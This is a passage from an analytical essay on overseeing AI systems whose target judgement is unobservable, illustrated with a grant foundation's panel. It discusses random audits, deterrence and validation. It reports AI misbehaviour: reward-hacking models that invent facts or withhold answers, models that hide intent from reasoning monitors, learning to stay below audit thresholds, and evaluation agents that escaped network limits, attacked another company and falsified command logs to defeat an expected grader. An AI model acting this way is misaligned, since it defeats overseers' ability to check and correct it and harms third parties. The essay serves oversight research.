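Now suppose that the officers' ratings reverse the panel's verdict at random in exactly 20% of cases. If the panel would approve a share v of applications, the share of high ratings is 0.2 + 0.6v. When 62% of the ratings are high, v must be 70%. The system can therefore learn what share of applications the panel would approve, both overall and for each kind of application, even though it never receives a verdict or is told which of its decisions were mistakes. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) describes the same three rates of growth for a broader family of games with a linear structure.

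But the 20% in this example comes from the designers. Partial monitoring assumes that the learner knows from the start how feedback depends on outcomes. The theory therefore shows what a learner can achieve once somebody has supplied the link between ratings and verdicts, but not how to discover that link.

Some researchers use a more lenient form of regret for hopeless games. For instance, one could compare the foundation's system with the best that anyone could do using the officers' ratings. A system could be perfect by that standard and still disagree with the panel on all 800 ambitious proposals.

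### The case for stable mechanisms

Supporters of unobservable targets can reply that people often reliably predict what would happen in situations that never arise. Engineers can calculate the load that would collapse a bridge without applying it, because steel behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the bridge. Everitt and colleagues' condition for counterfactual-reward agents rests on the same idea, that an agent can estimate a judgement nobody made if the mechanisms that would have produced it are stable and the agent can learn them.

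This is a good reply to the example of the 10,000 files. The two hypotheses fit the data equally well only because neither includes an account of how people reach their judgements. Suppose some officers, chosen at random, had a day for each application instead of an hour, and approved a third of the ambitious proposals because they had time to check the methods. The second hypothesis would then look much more plausible. A day is much shorter than the panel's month, but if checking methods affects a panel's judgements in the same way as an officer's, the day-long ratings are evidence about how the panel would judge.

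Causal models make this kind of reasoning precise. They give each variable an equation that says how it depends on its causes. To work out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one replaces that variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged.

Déletang and colleagues could watch an agent only once. They saw it take a red pill from a room whose gate happened to be open, and asked what it would have done if the gate to another room had been open instead. Using the measured behavior of two reference agents they had trained, one to collect red pills and one to collect green, they calculated a probability of 0.992 that the agent would again have chosen red. But they point out that such a counterfactual claim cannot be verified empirically, and that it is meaningful only if the analyst already knows something about the population the agent comes from.

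For the foundation, that population might be other expert panels that have deliberated for a month. The foundation would then have to assume that its own twelve experts would behave like those panels.

The assumption of stable mechanisms could be false. Some mechanisms may matter only in long deliberations. In the third week, one member might repeat an applicant's analysis and discover an error, or two members might quarrel and the others take sides. The hour-long ratings don't reflect either kind of event. The experts' values might also change. After a month of argument, a panel that began by valuing reliable results might decide that the foundation should take more risks, and a study of its earlier values might not have predicted this.

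Even a predictor with perfect knowledge of the experts' reasoning could get the verdict wrong because it lacked facts. A real panel could telephone a laboratory and ask for unpublished measurements, and its verdict would then depend on what they showed. The apparent mechanism might also result from how the foundation collected its data. If officers had chosen when to spend a whole day on a proposal, they might have picked proposals they already liked, and the extra time might have had no effect.

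A learned model can fail in this way even if it performs well in the conditions it was trained on. In another experiment, Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern quarter of a room. The agent succeeded with a probability of 0.986 when the reward was there, but 0.711, 0.507 and 0.230 when it was moved to the western, eastern and northern quarters. An agent in a small grid is a poor model of human judgement, but the result is still a reason for concern about the foundation's predictor. The researchers found the weakness by testing the agent with the reward in new places, and the foundation can't run an equivalent test because it has no month-long verdicts.

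The foundation can test part of the assumption, for example by running experiments to measure how accurately hour-long ratings predict day-long ones. But extrapolating from the longest deliberation on record to the month-long one will always rest on an assumption about people that the foundation has not checked.

### Asking about a world that contradicts the records

Another approach would be to describe the imaginary meeting to a system that estimates probabilities and ask it what the panel would decide. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of roughly this kind, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses them to estimate how probable an answer is, given a question and its context. The system has no goals of its own. Its forecasts could still influence what they predict,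 as a forecast about an election might, so Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about a simulated world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else.

That world contradicts the data if the data include any description of the Scientist AI at work, and conditional probability doesn't handle contradictions well. The probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

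Let B be the statement that the panel met to discuss a certain application, and A that it approved the application. According to the files, the panel never met. If the system is certain that the files are right, P(B) and P(A and B) are both zero, so the formula P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B) divides zero by zero. The product form, P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B), holds for any value of P(A | B), so an answer of 5% fits the data as well as 95%.

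Bengio and colleagues intend to train the system on an objective with a single optimal solution, which the system should approach as it gets more computing power. But if the objective only determines the probabilities of things that the data leave possible, two systems could both reach the optimum and still make completely different predictions about the panel.

A careful system would never be completely certain of the files, so P(B) would be tiny but not zero, and the formula would give a definite answer. Suppose the system sees a one-in-a-million chance that somebody concealed a meeting of the panel, and a one-in-ten-million chance that the panel met and a clerk forgot to record it. If it has to suppose that the panel met, concealment is ten times as likely as forgetfulness, so the system is about 91% confident that somebody hid the meeting. It will then predict the sort of verdict that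 people want to hide. This is sensible reasoning about what happened if the files are wrong, but the foundation wanted to know what would have happened if it had convened the panel.

A causal model can express the right question by replacing the equation that determines whether the panel meets and keeping everything else. The files then no longer contradict the assumption that the panel meets. But the answer depends on the equation for what the panel decides when it meets, and since the panel never has, that equation has never been tested against data.

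The designers also have to choose what else is different in a world without the Scientist AI. Its developers might have run out of money, a law might have prohibited it, or a competitor might have built something similar, and a forecast of share prices could differ in each case. Asking about a world in which the Scientist AI exists but affects nothing avoids this particular choice. The same approach doesn't work for the panel, because the foundation wants to know the effect of holding the meeting.

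### Would there have been a verdict?

Even a perfect causal model might not produce a single verdict. Suppose the twelve experts would have split evenly on an application, and the result would have depended on who spoke first on the second morning. The foundation never specified a speaking order, so its definition of V(x) does not determine whether the panel approves.

Philosophers disagree about such cases, for example about how a fair coin that nobody tossed would have landed. Robert Stalnaker held that it either would have landed heads or would have landed tails, though it may be indeterminate which. The claim that it would have landed heads may then be neither true nor false. David Lewis held that this claim is false, as is the claim that it would have landed tails, and that we can say only that the coin might have landed either way. So neither view provides a fact that would make it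 true that the coin would have landed heads.

Theories that define a person's good as what a fully informed adviser would want for them face a similar objection. The adviser would have to learn what many different lives are like, and her preference among them might depend on the order in which she learned about them.

Some evidence suggests that real people's considered judgements depend on such details. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after the experimenters argued for one of the answers. If an experimenter's arguments can do this, twelve experts could reach quite different conclusions after a month, depending on which arguments they heard and when. Christiano's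 recursive definition of considered judgement has the same problem in mathematical form, since more than one set of answers can satisfy it.

Some verdicts are still determinate, since any competent panel would reject a proposal with fabricated data, whoever spoke first. The foundation could also change its target to the probability that the panel would approve, across all the ways the meeting might have gone. If the panel would approve an application in 60% of these meetings, a system that answers "60%" is right, while a system that has to fund or reject can agree with at most 60% of them. But somebody has to decide which meetings to include and how much weight to give each one, because the data don't determine either choice.

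Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, takes the more radical position that no true target exists objectively as a "universally accessible object". Yang proposes replacing the true target with "Democratic Supervision", in which experts and non-experts contribute several judgements, each of which may be inaccurate and none of which is final. For the foundation, this might mean keeping the views of officers, referees and applicants side by side instead of treating them all as clues to what the panel would have said.

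Yang assumes that the target does not exist and doesn't try to prove it. The wording also allows for a target that exists but that not everyone can access. Yang even lets researchers make the assumption when the target physically exists, and did so in an experiment on finding bicycle lanes in street photographs. The assumption is therefore more a decision about how to do research than a claim about what exists.

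Yang reports that, in a simulated test, the method eventually came close to an underlying structure that the learner could not access. But showing this requires having the structure to compare the result with. The foundation could adopt Democratic Supervision and check its system against the recorded judgements, but it would then be giving up the panel's verdict as its target.

If the foundation keeps the panel as its target, training still needs a definite answer for every application, and the predictor will supply one even where the panel's verdict is indeterminate. In those cases there is no single verdict for V̂(x) to match, and an audit would show only one way the meeting could have gone. What the foundation funds will depend on how the designers built the predictor and on anyone, including the system, who can influence it.

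## What does it prove to run the deliberation on a random sample of cases?

The foundation could avoid this problem by letting the panel meet occasionally. A few dozen meetings would probably show whether the panel would have overruled the officers on the 800 ambitious proposals, which ten million more files would not. If the foundation picked 50 of its 10,000 applications at random and convened the panel for each, it would have about a 98% chance of including at least one ambitious proposal. If the panel then approved a proposal that the officers had rated low, the foundation would know that the two don't always agree.

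This would take 50 person-years of expert work. The target would also no longer be strictly unobservable, since somebody would have recorded its value for 50 applications.

### Choosing the cases after the system has decided

Christiano calls this arrangement counterfactual oversight. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he presents it as a small change to what developers already do. They normally label some examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. This can fail when the world changes and the old examples become less relevant, or when the examples contain a coincidence, like the floor that predicted the pill's position in the maze experiment. Developers can respond by continuing to collect labels after deployment and by making the training examples as similar as possible to the real cases, ideally a random subset of them.

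Under counterfactual oversight, a random draw determines whether the overseer will judge a case, but only after the system has made its decision. The judged cases become new training data. Christiano argues that if the system can't predict the draw, there can't be any noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the rest. A system that behaves well on the training cases must therefore behave well on the others.

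In the foundation's terms, let A be 1 if the panel audits an application and 0 if it doesn't. The draw is independent of the application, the system's decision and the verdict the panel would reach, so

P(d(x) ≠ V(x) | A = 1) = P(d(x) ≠ V(x) | A = 0).

This equation holds regardless of how the system works or what it is trying to achieve, so unlike the proofs about tampering incentives, it also applies to a trained network whose real objective nobody knows. With random audits, a network that would behave differently when unchecked still has to make each decision before it can detect whether that decision will be checked.

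The sample must be drawn after the system has made its decisions. Suppose the foundation chose 1% of applications in advance and booked a meeting room for each panel. A system that could read the room calendar could match the panel's decision on every audited application and decide the other 99% by different criteria. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to prevent this. He expects less demanding methods to be enough in most cases, and uses the strict version to check that a robust solution exists.

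Wei Dai observed that Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is the same idea in different words. An erasure event is the random draw that selects an episode for training. In machine learning terms, the counterfactual oracle is ordinary supervised learning, except that it is online (the system never stops learning) and its training episodes are a random selection of the real ones. The people who produce the labels may read the question but not the oracle's answer.

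This equivalence makes the oracle easier to assess, because the statistics of random samples apply to it directly. But the oracle shares a weakness of online learning. Wei Dai warns that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly, possibly in a malign way, while it is adjusting to new conditions.

### What ten agreements are worth

At Christiano's illustrative rate of 0.001%, a million decisions lead to about ten audits. Suppose the system agrees with the overseer in all ten. If it disagreed in a share q of all cases, the probability of ten agreements in a row would be (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 26%. Ten perfect audits therefore give a 95% upper bound on disagreement of about 26%, so the overseer can't rule out that the system gets a quarter of its decisions wrong.

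For larger samples without a single disagreement, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits:

| Audits, all in agreement | 95% upper bound on disagreement | Decisions needed at a rate of 0.001% | Work for the foundation's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 million | 10 person-years |
| 100 | 3% | 10 million | 100 person-years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 million | 3,000 person-years |
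| 3 million | 0.0001% | 300 billion | 3 million person-years |

One disagreement among the first ten audits would raise the bound from 26% to 39%.

Rare failures are much harder to find. If a system makes a disastrous decision once in a million cases, the chance that 3,000 audits include one is about 0.3%. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the overseer would need about three million audits.

A more common failure is discovered sooner, but just as many failures occur before the first discovery. At a rate of 0.001%, each bad decision has a one in 100,000 chance of being audited. On average, the system makes about 100,000 bad decisions before an audit catches one, whether it makes them every minute or once a week. Even if the foundation audited 1% of applications, about 100 mistakes would go undetected for every one the panel found.

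Random audits make sense for a long series of small, reversible decisions, but they provide little protection against a single decision that nobody can undo. A foundation could live with 100 wasted grants. However, Christiano's essay on the human in the counterfactual loop, also on Arbital, begins with systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or make war.

The bound also applies only to the conditions in which the overseer drew the sample. Wei Dai describes an extreme case, in which an oracle comes to believe it is probably inside a simulation whose operators will step in at a specific moment and change its training signal. It could give good answers until then, and at that moment write whatever it expects the operators to reward. No number of earlier audits would reveal this. A more ordinary case would be a system that learned the panel's views on every existing field of research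 and then received applications from a new one.

The foundation can learn more from ten meetings if it already suspects where the system is weak. Ten applications drawn at random from the whole pile have only a 57% chance of including an ambitious proposal. The foundation could instead draw five at random from the ambitious proposals and five from the rest, then weight each group by its share of the pile when it calculates the overall rate of disagreement. The equation still holds within each group, provided the system can't predict the draw. But this helps only with weaknesses that somebody has already thought of.

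Christiano suggests recording the circumstances of a decision and testing whether an AI system or a human better predicts the result of a long deliberation. If the system does, he thinks the objection to automated decisions becomes substantially weaker. The foundation may therefore need to know only whether its system predicts the panel better than its officers do.

Ten audits may not settle even that. Suppose the officers match the panel in seven cases, and the system matches it in those seven and two more. The comparison then depends on the two cases where they differ. If the system and the officers were equally good, there would still be a one in four chance that the system matched the panel in both.

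The system may also disagree with the panel because another panel would have decided differently, for example if the verdict can depend on who speaks first. The foundation could measure how often this happens by convening two panels for some cases. If nine out of ten possible meetings on each application would go the same way, two panels would agree 82% of the time, and even an ideal system would match a single panel only 90% of the time.

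### Audits as a deterrent

An audit measures the system, but if audited decisions affect the system's reward, the possibility of an audit may also change what it does. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses a related arrangement, in which the AI can't tell whether a task is real or part of a test. This uncertainty might lead a misaligned AI to reveal its misalignment, or compel it to behave as its overseers prefer. A system that behaves well only because of this uncertainty would be good enough for the foundation until the system learned to tell tests from real tasks.

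Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested what different kinds of audit do during training. They trained language models with one to two billion parameters to earn high scores from a proxy reward model, a small language model trained to imitate judgements of quality. They measured true quality by the average score of two larger reward models, which they call the gold reward. The proxy is comparable to the foundation's officers and the gold reward to its panel, although the gold reward also comes from learned models rather than human deliberation.

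Wang and colleagues put both rewards on a common scale and use "rent," a term from economics, for the amount by which the proxy reward exceeds the gold reward. If training raises the proxy reward by 2 units but the gold reward by only 1.2, 40% of the proxy gain is rent.

They trained two model families against each of two proxies. By the end of training, rent made up 41%, 43%, 61% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward across the four combinations. The gold reward mostly levelled off and didn't collapse. In one run, rent grew from 7% of the gain after 50 training steps to 39% after 600, because the proxy reward kept rising after the gold reward had stopped.

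The models learned different behaviors depending on the proxy's mistakes. One proxy gave high scores to confident details. Models trained on it invented facts in 97% to 100% of cases when Wang and colleagues asked them about laws, novels and companies that don't exist. The other proxy gave high scores to displays of diligence. The two model families trained on it left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. A foundation that trained a system on its officers' ratings should likewise expect it to learn whatever those officers overrate.

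Wang and colleagues then added audits to one of the four combinations. They audited each answer with probability p, and an audit replaced the answer's proxy reward with the gold reward. If the rent exceeded a tolerance, the audit also imposed a fine of F times the excess. In the main comparison they kept p × F equal to 1, so rarer audits carried larger fines. According to classical economic deterrence theory, all these pairings of p and F should work equally well.

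Since the audits fed the gold reward into training, Wang and colleagues no longer treated it as a neutral measure. They asked two language models from an unrelated family to compare the final answers with those the model gave before reinforcement learning:

| Audits during training | Answers audited | Fine (F) | Wins against the earlier model | Rent as a share of proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
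| None | 0% | none | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | none | 75.7% | below 0% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by an average of 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare audits halved the share of rent but barely improved the answers. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because a rare, very large fine makes a few answers dominate each training update.

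Most of the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%. Raising it further to 20% added only half a point, less than the variation among the three runs at 5%. The evidence for auditing fairly often is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a 20% rate in particular.

Even when audits were rare, this experiment used far more of them than any panel could manage. Each run produced 307,200 answers, so an audit rate of 2% meant about 6,000 audits. At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, there would have been about three. An overseer who needs a month per case can use audits to estimate how often the system goes wrong, but can't provide the frequent corrections that helped in this experiment.

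An answer received a targeted audit whenever the main proxy's score for it was well above that of a second proxy from a different model family. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of answers would initially exceed it, but the two proxies' scores diverged during training and the rate rose to 8.2%. Per thousand audits, targeted audits raised the win rate by 0.26 points and random ones by 0.28, so targeting wasn't more efficient.

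A system could also learn a fixed rule. In tax data, economists look for "bunching", an unusual number of people who report just less than the amount that would trigger a higher rate or a stricter inspection. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 3.7% more answers than expected just below the threshold for a targeted audit. In a comparison run with random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference of 3.6 points could be due to chance (95% interval −0.2 to 7.6). The audit rate also rose, so the model did not evade the audits on a large scale. The result is at most an early sign that small models can learn to stay below a threshold.

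Targeting also limits validation, because if the panel judges only suspicious applications, its rate of disagreement with the system doesn't apply to the rest. To estimate the overall rate, the foundation would need to give every application some known chance of an audit, even the ones that look fine.

### When the system can hide what it did

The models in that experiment couldn't conceal anything, because the audit always revealed the gold reward. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies an agent that can break the rules and then hide the evidence.

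They start from the economics of law enforcement. A sanction deters misconduct if the expected sanction exceeds the gain, or p × F > g, where p is the audit probability, F the sanction and g the gain. At an audit rate of 0.001%, deterring a violation worth 1 point would take a sanction of more than 100,000 points. Fines on people are limited because people run out of money or refuse to take part, but an AI agent's provider writes the agent's objective and can make the sanction as large as it likes.

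Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model, provided evidence of the violation survives concealment and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will happen. If the agent can erase the evidence, larger sanctions don't solve the problem. The provider then has to make concealment harder, leave fewer ways to do it, or reduce what the agent gains from a violation, for instance by giving it credit for stopping when it can't finish a task legitimately.

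The apparent conflict with the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where rare, severe fines worked poorly, comes from a difference between the agents. Gans and Holden model an agent that understands the rules and weighs the consequences, while a network in training changes only in response to the fines it receives, and with rare audits it receives hardly any. Gans and Holden's result is more relevant to a capable system that already reasons about how its overseers will evaluate it, though such a system would also be better at concealment.

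Audits may make the remaining violations harder to find. In Gans and Holden's model, stronger auditing deters some agents, but those that still break the rules put more effort into hiding it. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* points out that a lower detection rate among these agents wouldn't necessarily mean the problem had gone away. Suppose agents commit 100 violations and a thorough inspection would uncover half of them. After the provider strengthens its audits, agents commit 60, but an inspection would uncover only a fifth. The number of violations inspectors can find falls from 50 to 12, or 76%, while the true number falls by 40%.

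Gans and Holden apply their conditions to a real case. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their task was to exploit certain vulnerabilities and submit the secret strings, or "flags", they found by doing so. Many agents had already obtained the flags in unauthorised ways. Public information about the benchmark led them to expect the grader to check how they had obtained each flag, so they went on attacking other systems to find a way around this check. Some worked out how to falsify a record of their commands.

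OpenAI's grader didn't perform any such check, so the agents were trying to defeat an evaluation that they expected but that didn't exist. This is a problem for the argument that a system has nothing to corrupt if nobody ever evaluates it. Even if the foundation cancelled its panel for good, a system that still expected an audit might try to interfere with it. To get the full benefit of cancelling the panel, the foundation would have to convince the system that the panel had been cancelled.

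The people who carry out audits have incentives too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a game between a "solver", which can behave well or badly, and an "auditor", which decides whether to check. The auditor earns a reward r_catch for catching bad behaviour, pays r_audit for each check and loses r_fp for a false alarm. The solver gains Ω from bad behaviour but loses a penalty D if an audit catches it. In the balanced state of the game, where neither side would do better by changing its behaviour, the rates are

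- good behaviour: (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)
- audits: Ω / D.

The penalty D does not appear in the formula for good behaviour. Suppose a catch is worth 10, a check costs 1, false alarms cost nothing and bad behaviour gains the solver 1. The solver then behaves well 90% of the time. With a penalty of 10, the auditor checks 10% of cases. If the designers raise the penalty to 100, checking becomes less worthwhile, so the auditor checks only 1% of cases and the solver still misbehaves 10% of the time.

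Agarwal and colleagues don't expect trained models to settle into this balance, because it generally isn't stable. They therefore keep adjusting the rewards of both models during training. In an experiment with a seven-billion-parameter language model, this reduced hallucinations in programming tasks by as much as 52%. The foundation has a simpler option, because it doesn't need to let anyone decide whether an audit is worthwhile. The panel meets whenever a random draw selects a case, even if it has found nothing wrong for years.

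### Does checking bring tampering back?

Audits bring back some of the things a system could tamper with. How serious this is depends on what the overseer sees and what the developers do with the result.

If the panel reads the system's recommendation before reaching a verdict, a system that could persuade the twelve experts of anything would agree with the panel in every audit. The statistics would still be correct, since the system could also have persuaded the panel in the other cases. But the verdict V(x) would depend on the system's arguments, and random sampling would not reveal this because those arguments would influence every sampled case.

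Armstrong's automatic scoring avoids this, and the foundation can copy it by hiding the system's recommendation from the panel and having a simple program check whether d(x) equals V(x). The foundation could also measure the system's influence by convening two panels for each application and showing the recommendation to only one of them. If the panels that read the recommendation agree with it much more often than the others do, the system's arguments are changing the verdicts.

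This works because the panel can answer the question "fund or reject?" on its own. It doesn't work if the system writes something that nobody else would have written in the same way, such as a research plan or a long computer program, because the overseer then has to read the output to judge it. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that an agent maximising a reward the overseer controls can be hard to oversee, even if the overseer is smarter. The overseer's rating has to estimate the output's true value so well that the agent can't do better by aiming at the rating instead. But a system that writes a research plan has information the panel lacks about which figures it made up, and the panel might have to check them all to find out.

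The next danger is that Christiano's audited cases are training data, so they don't automatically count as validation, which has to be independent of the training signal. The foundation can solve part of this problem by recording whether the system's decision agrees with the panel's verdict before updating the system. Because the system hasn't yet trained on that case, the record is a fair test of it as it was at that moment. The record doesn't show how the updated system would do, and testing that system on the same case would mostly show whether it remembers the answer.

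Developers can also spoil a check without training on it. Suppose the foundation builds 100 versions of its system, each of which would agree with the panel on 90% of all applications, and picks the version that does best on the same 100 audits. If the versions make their mistakes independently, there is a 54% chance that at least one will agree with the panel 97 times or more. In that case, the foundation would report an agreement rate of at least 97% for a system whose true rate is 90%.

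If the check also has a systematic flaw, selection can make the system worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calculates an artificial example with five possible outputs and no model training, in which the scorer gives its highest score to a rare, poor output. An output picked at random has an average true value of 0.31. Drawing several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score at first raises this average to about 0.68. But with thousands of draws, the rare output is almost always drawn and selected, and the average falls towards 0.10.

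Wahi also describes a real case in which somebody revised only the written instructions of a language model system. One revision raised the share of explanations that an automated judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had picked up words that made the judge more likely to accept an explanation, but its precision at identifying defects, its actual task, hadn't changed.

Hiding individual results from the developers only partly solves the problem because, as Wahi points out, even an overall score leaks information if people repeatedly use it to choose between versions or decide when to stop. Reusable holdout methods from statistics slow this leak. A program compares the system's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, the program reports only the training score, which the developers already knew. If they differ, it reports the hidden score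 with random noise added, and it allows only a limited number of such reports. This lets developers ask many more questions before the hidden data become useless. But it limits only the information that leaks through the program's answers. It can't stop a system that is able to open the file of verdicts, or correct a panel that the system has persuaded.

New cases and new judges also solve different problems, as Wahi notes. If the foundation audits new applications with the same panel, it will discover whether the system has memorised old verdicts, but not whether it has learned to exploit a prejudice that all twelve members share. A different panel might reveal the prejudice. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, two language models from an unrelated family served as the different panel, and without them the rare, severe audits would have looked more successful than they were.

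A similar problem arises with the written reasoning that many language models produce before they answer. Developers can read it for signs that a model is cheating. But Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and others, in which models trained against a monitor that read this reasoning learned to hide their intent. One precaution is to hide the reasoning from the automated graders that determine the reward. People can still read it, and it is less likely that training has taught the model what to leave out. The precaution weakens if developers discard every version of the model whose reasoning looks bad, because this also selects for reasoning that looks good.

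The verdicts also need protection. The foundation could adapt an alarm that Wahi describes by adding a few invented applications to its file of verdicts, each with an answer that no sensible reader would give, such as approval for a proposal with openly fabricated data. A system that assesses these applications honestly will disagree with the recorded answers. A system that gives a recorded answer may have read the file, but the match could also be a coincidence or a fault in the test, so Wahi treats it as a reason to investigate and not as proof of cheating. A careful system might also recognise the trap and avoid it.

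Audits are therefore safest when nobody acts on them, but such audits are also the hardest to justify when each takes a person-year. If the foundation could run 20 panels a year, it might use ten to improve the system and withhold the other ten verdicts until it had chosen its final version. Even if the system agreed with all ten withheld verdicts, the upper bound on its disagreement rate would be 26%. If those verdicts revealed a problem and the foundation fixed it, it would need ten new panels to test the revised system.

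## What can be tested when the deliberation can never be run?

With enough money, the foundation could convene its panel a few times a year. Some other deliberations can't be run even once. Christiano's 2012 construction, for example, requires a human brain to reflect for centuries, and a month-long meeting would be a crude substitute for that. Developers with such a target have to compare the system with something they can observe.

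Suppose the foundation can bring its twelve experts together for a week but never for a month. Let W(x) be their verdict after a week. For yes-or-no decisions, the system's error rate then has an upper limit:

P(d ≠ V) ≤ P(d ≠ W) + P(W ≠ V).

When a system differs from the month-long verdict, either it also differs from the week-long verdict or the two verdicts differ from each other. Its error rate, measured against the month-long verdict, is therefore at most the sum of the rates of these two disagreements. The foundation can measure the first rate by holding week-long meetings, but it needs month-long verdicts to measure the second. Suppose the system differs from the week-long panel in 5% of cases. If the two verdicts differ in 10% of cases, the system's error rate is between 5% and 15%. If they differ in 40%, it is between 35% and 45%. Even a system that always matched the week-long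 panel would be wrong in every case where that panel was wrong.

### From minutes to a month

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to predict people's slow judgements using their fast ones, which are much easier to collect. They had a target like Christiano's in mind. Evans's slides on the project, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe an agent that takes the action people would approve of most highly after slow judgement.

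Volunteers made estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They also judged whether politicians' statements were true, and for these they could search the web. For each question, they gave a probability within seconds and could then revise it twice. They made their "slow" judgement after at most about four minutes for the estimates and eight for the political statements.

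One of the best methods simply pooled everyone's answers to the same question and fitted a regression to them. Its mean squared error was as follows:

| Method | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Regression, trained on all the slow answers in the training set | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Regression, trained on slow answers for 3% of cases | 0.114 | 0.127 |
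| Always predict the true answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The gains over guessing were modest, especially for the political statements. Evans and colleagues say their dataset has serious limitations. The slow judgements were too similar to the fast ones, and the researchers couldn't distinguish differences between people from noise.

The last row shows that predicting the right answer is different from predicting what people will conclude. People were often unsure or wrong even after their extra minutes, so a predictor that always gave the true answer did worse than one that always gave 50%. A system that correctly identified which research projects would succeed might also predict the foundation's panel poorly.

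Even in the hardest version of this test, the training data contained some slow answers, but the foundation would have no month-long verdicts to train on. The experiment also doesn't test the step from eight minutes to a month, or the step from one person to a group of twelve.

The foundation could shorten the first step by measuring how approvals change with review time. It could randomly assign each application to be reviewed for an hour, a day or a week, then compare the shares of ambitious proposals that officers approve. Suppose the shares are 20%, 32% and 38%. Two rules fit these measurements exactly. If the increase halves each time, from 12 points to 6 and then to 3, officers with a month would approve 41%. If the increase falls by 6 points each time, it reaches zero and the share stays at 38%.

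The foundation can test a rule before relying on it by using the results after an hour and a day of deliberation to predict the result after a week. If the share rose by the same amount at each step, it would reach 44% after a week. That doesn't match the observed share, so the foundation could already discard that rule. A rule that kept passing such tests for many kinds of application would deserve some trust.

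It could still fail if something happens only in long deliberations, such as a member redoing an applicant's analysis in the third week. If this revealed fatal errors in a third of the proposals that the panel would otherwise have approved, the share approved after a month would be about 27% instead of 41%, and no one could predict the drop from the first three measurements.

The series can also mislead if longer deliberations differ from shorter ones in more than length. An officer with an hour reads alone, while a panel with a month argues, calls laboratories and votes. To separate the effect of time from these other differences, the foundation could give some panels only a day and compare their verdicts with those of individual officers who also had a day.

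A correct forecast of the share of proposals the panel would approve wouldn't tell the foundation which ones. For example, if 38 out of 100 proposals pass after a week and 38 pass after a month, the two lists could be identical or have no proposals in common. A system trained to match the week-long list would match the month-long list perfectly in the first case and be wrong about 76 proposals in the second.

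### Simulating the meeting

Another approach is to simulate the deliberation, with language models playing the participants. Deliberative polls provide a way to test this. Their organisers survey a group of citizens, give them balanced information, let them discuss the issue and then survey them again.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used a South Korean poll from 2017 on whether to resume or halt the construction of two nuclear reactors. With each of six language models, they created 498 simulated participants from the survey records of real respondents, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated participants read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated for three rounds in groups of six. The share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side, changed like this:

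| Stage | Real panel | Six simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After the information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After the discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. Anyone who assumed the discussion would change nothing would have predicted 59.3%, which was wrong by 0.1 points, while the simulations were wrong by 10 to 29 points. If the foundation had extended the first change in a straight line, it would have predicted 61.6%, which is also less accurate than assuming no change.

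When Jang and colleagues asked the models directly how the real poll had ended, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Giving the power plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the real result.

In a related experiment on environmental and family policy, two other language models scored the simulated debates as respectful and increasingly responsive to what others had said. But when participants could not see each other's contributions, the groups in five of the six models still reached nearly the same final positions. In the reactor poll, the final shares with and without exchange differed by at most 9 points. A transcript that reads like good deliberation is therefore weak evidence that the arguments changed anyone's mind.

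The simulated people were also too much alike. Jang and colleagues gave them a survey that asked for a first and second choice from a list. Two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time. Two such people simulated by the study's main model did so 46% to 47% of the time. A simulated panel of twelve experts might therefore contain far fewer than twelve points of view.

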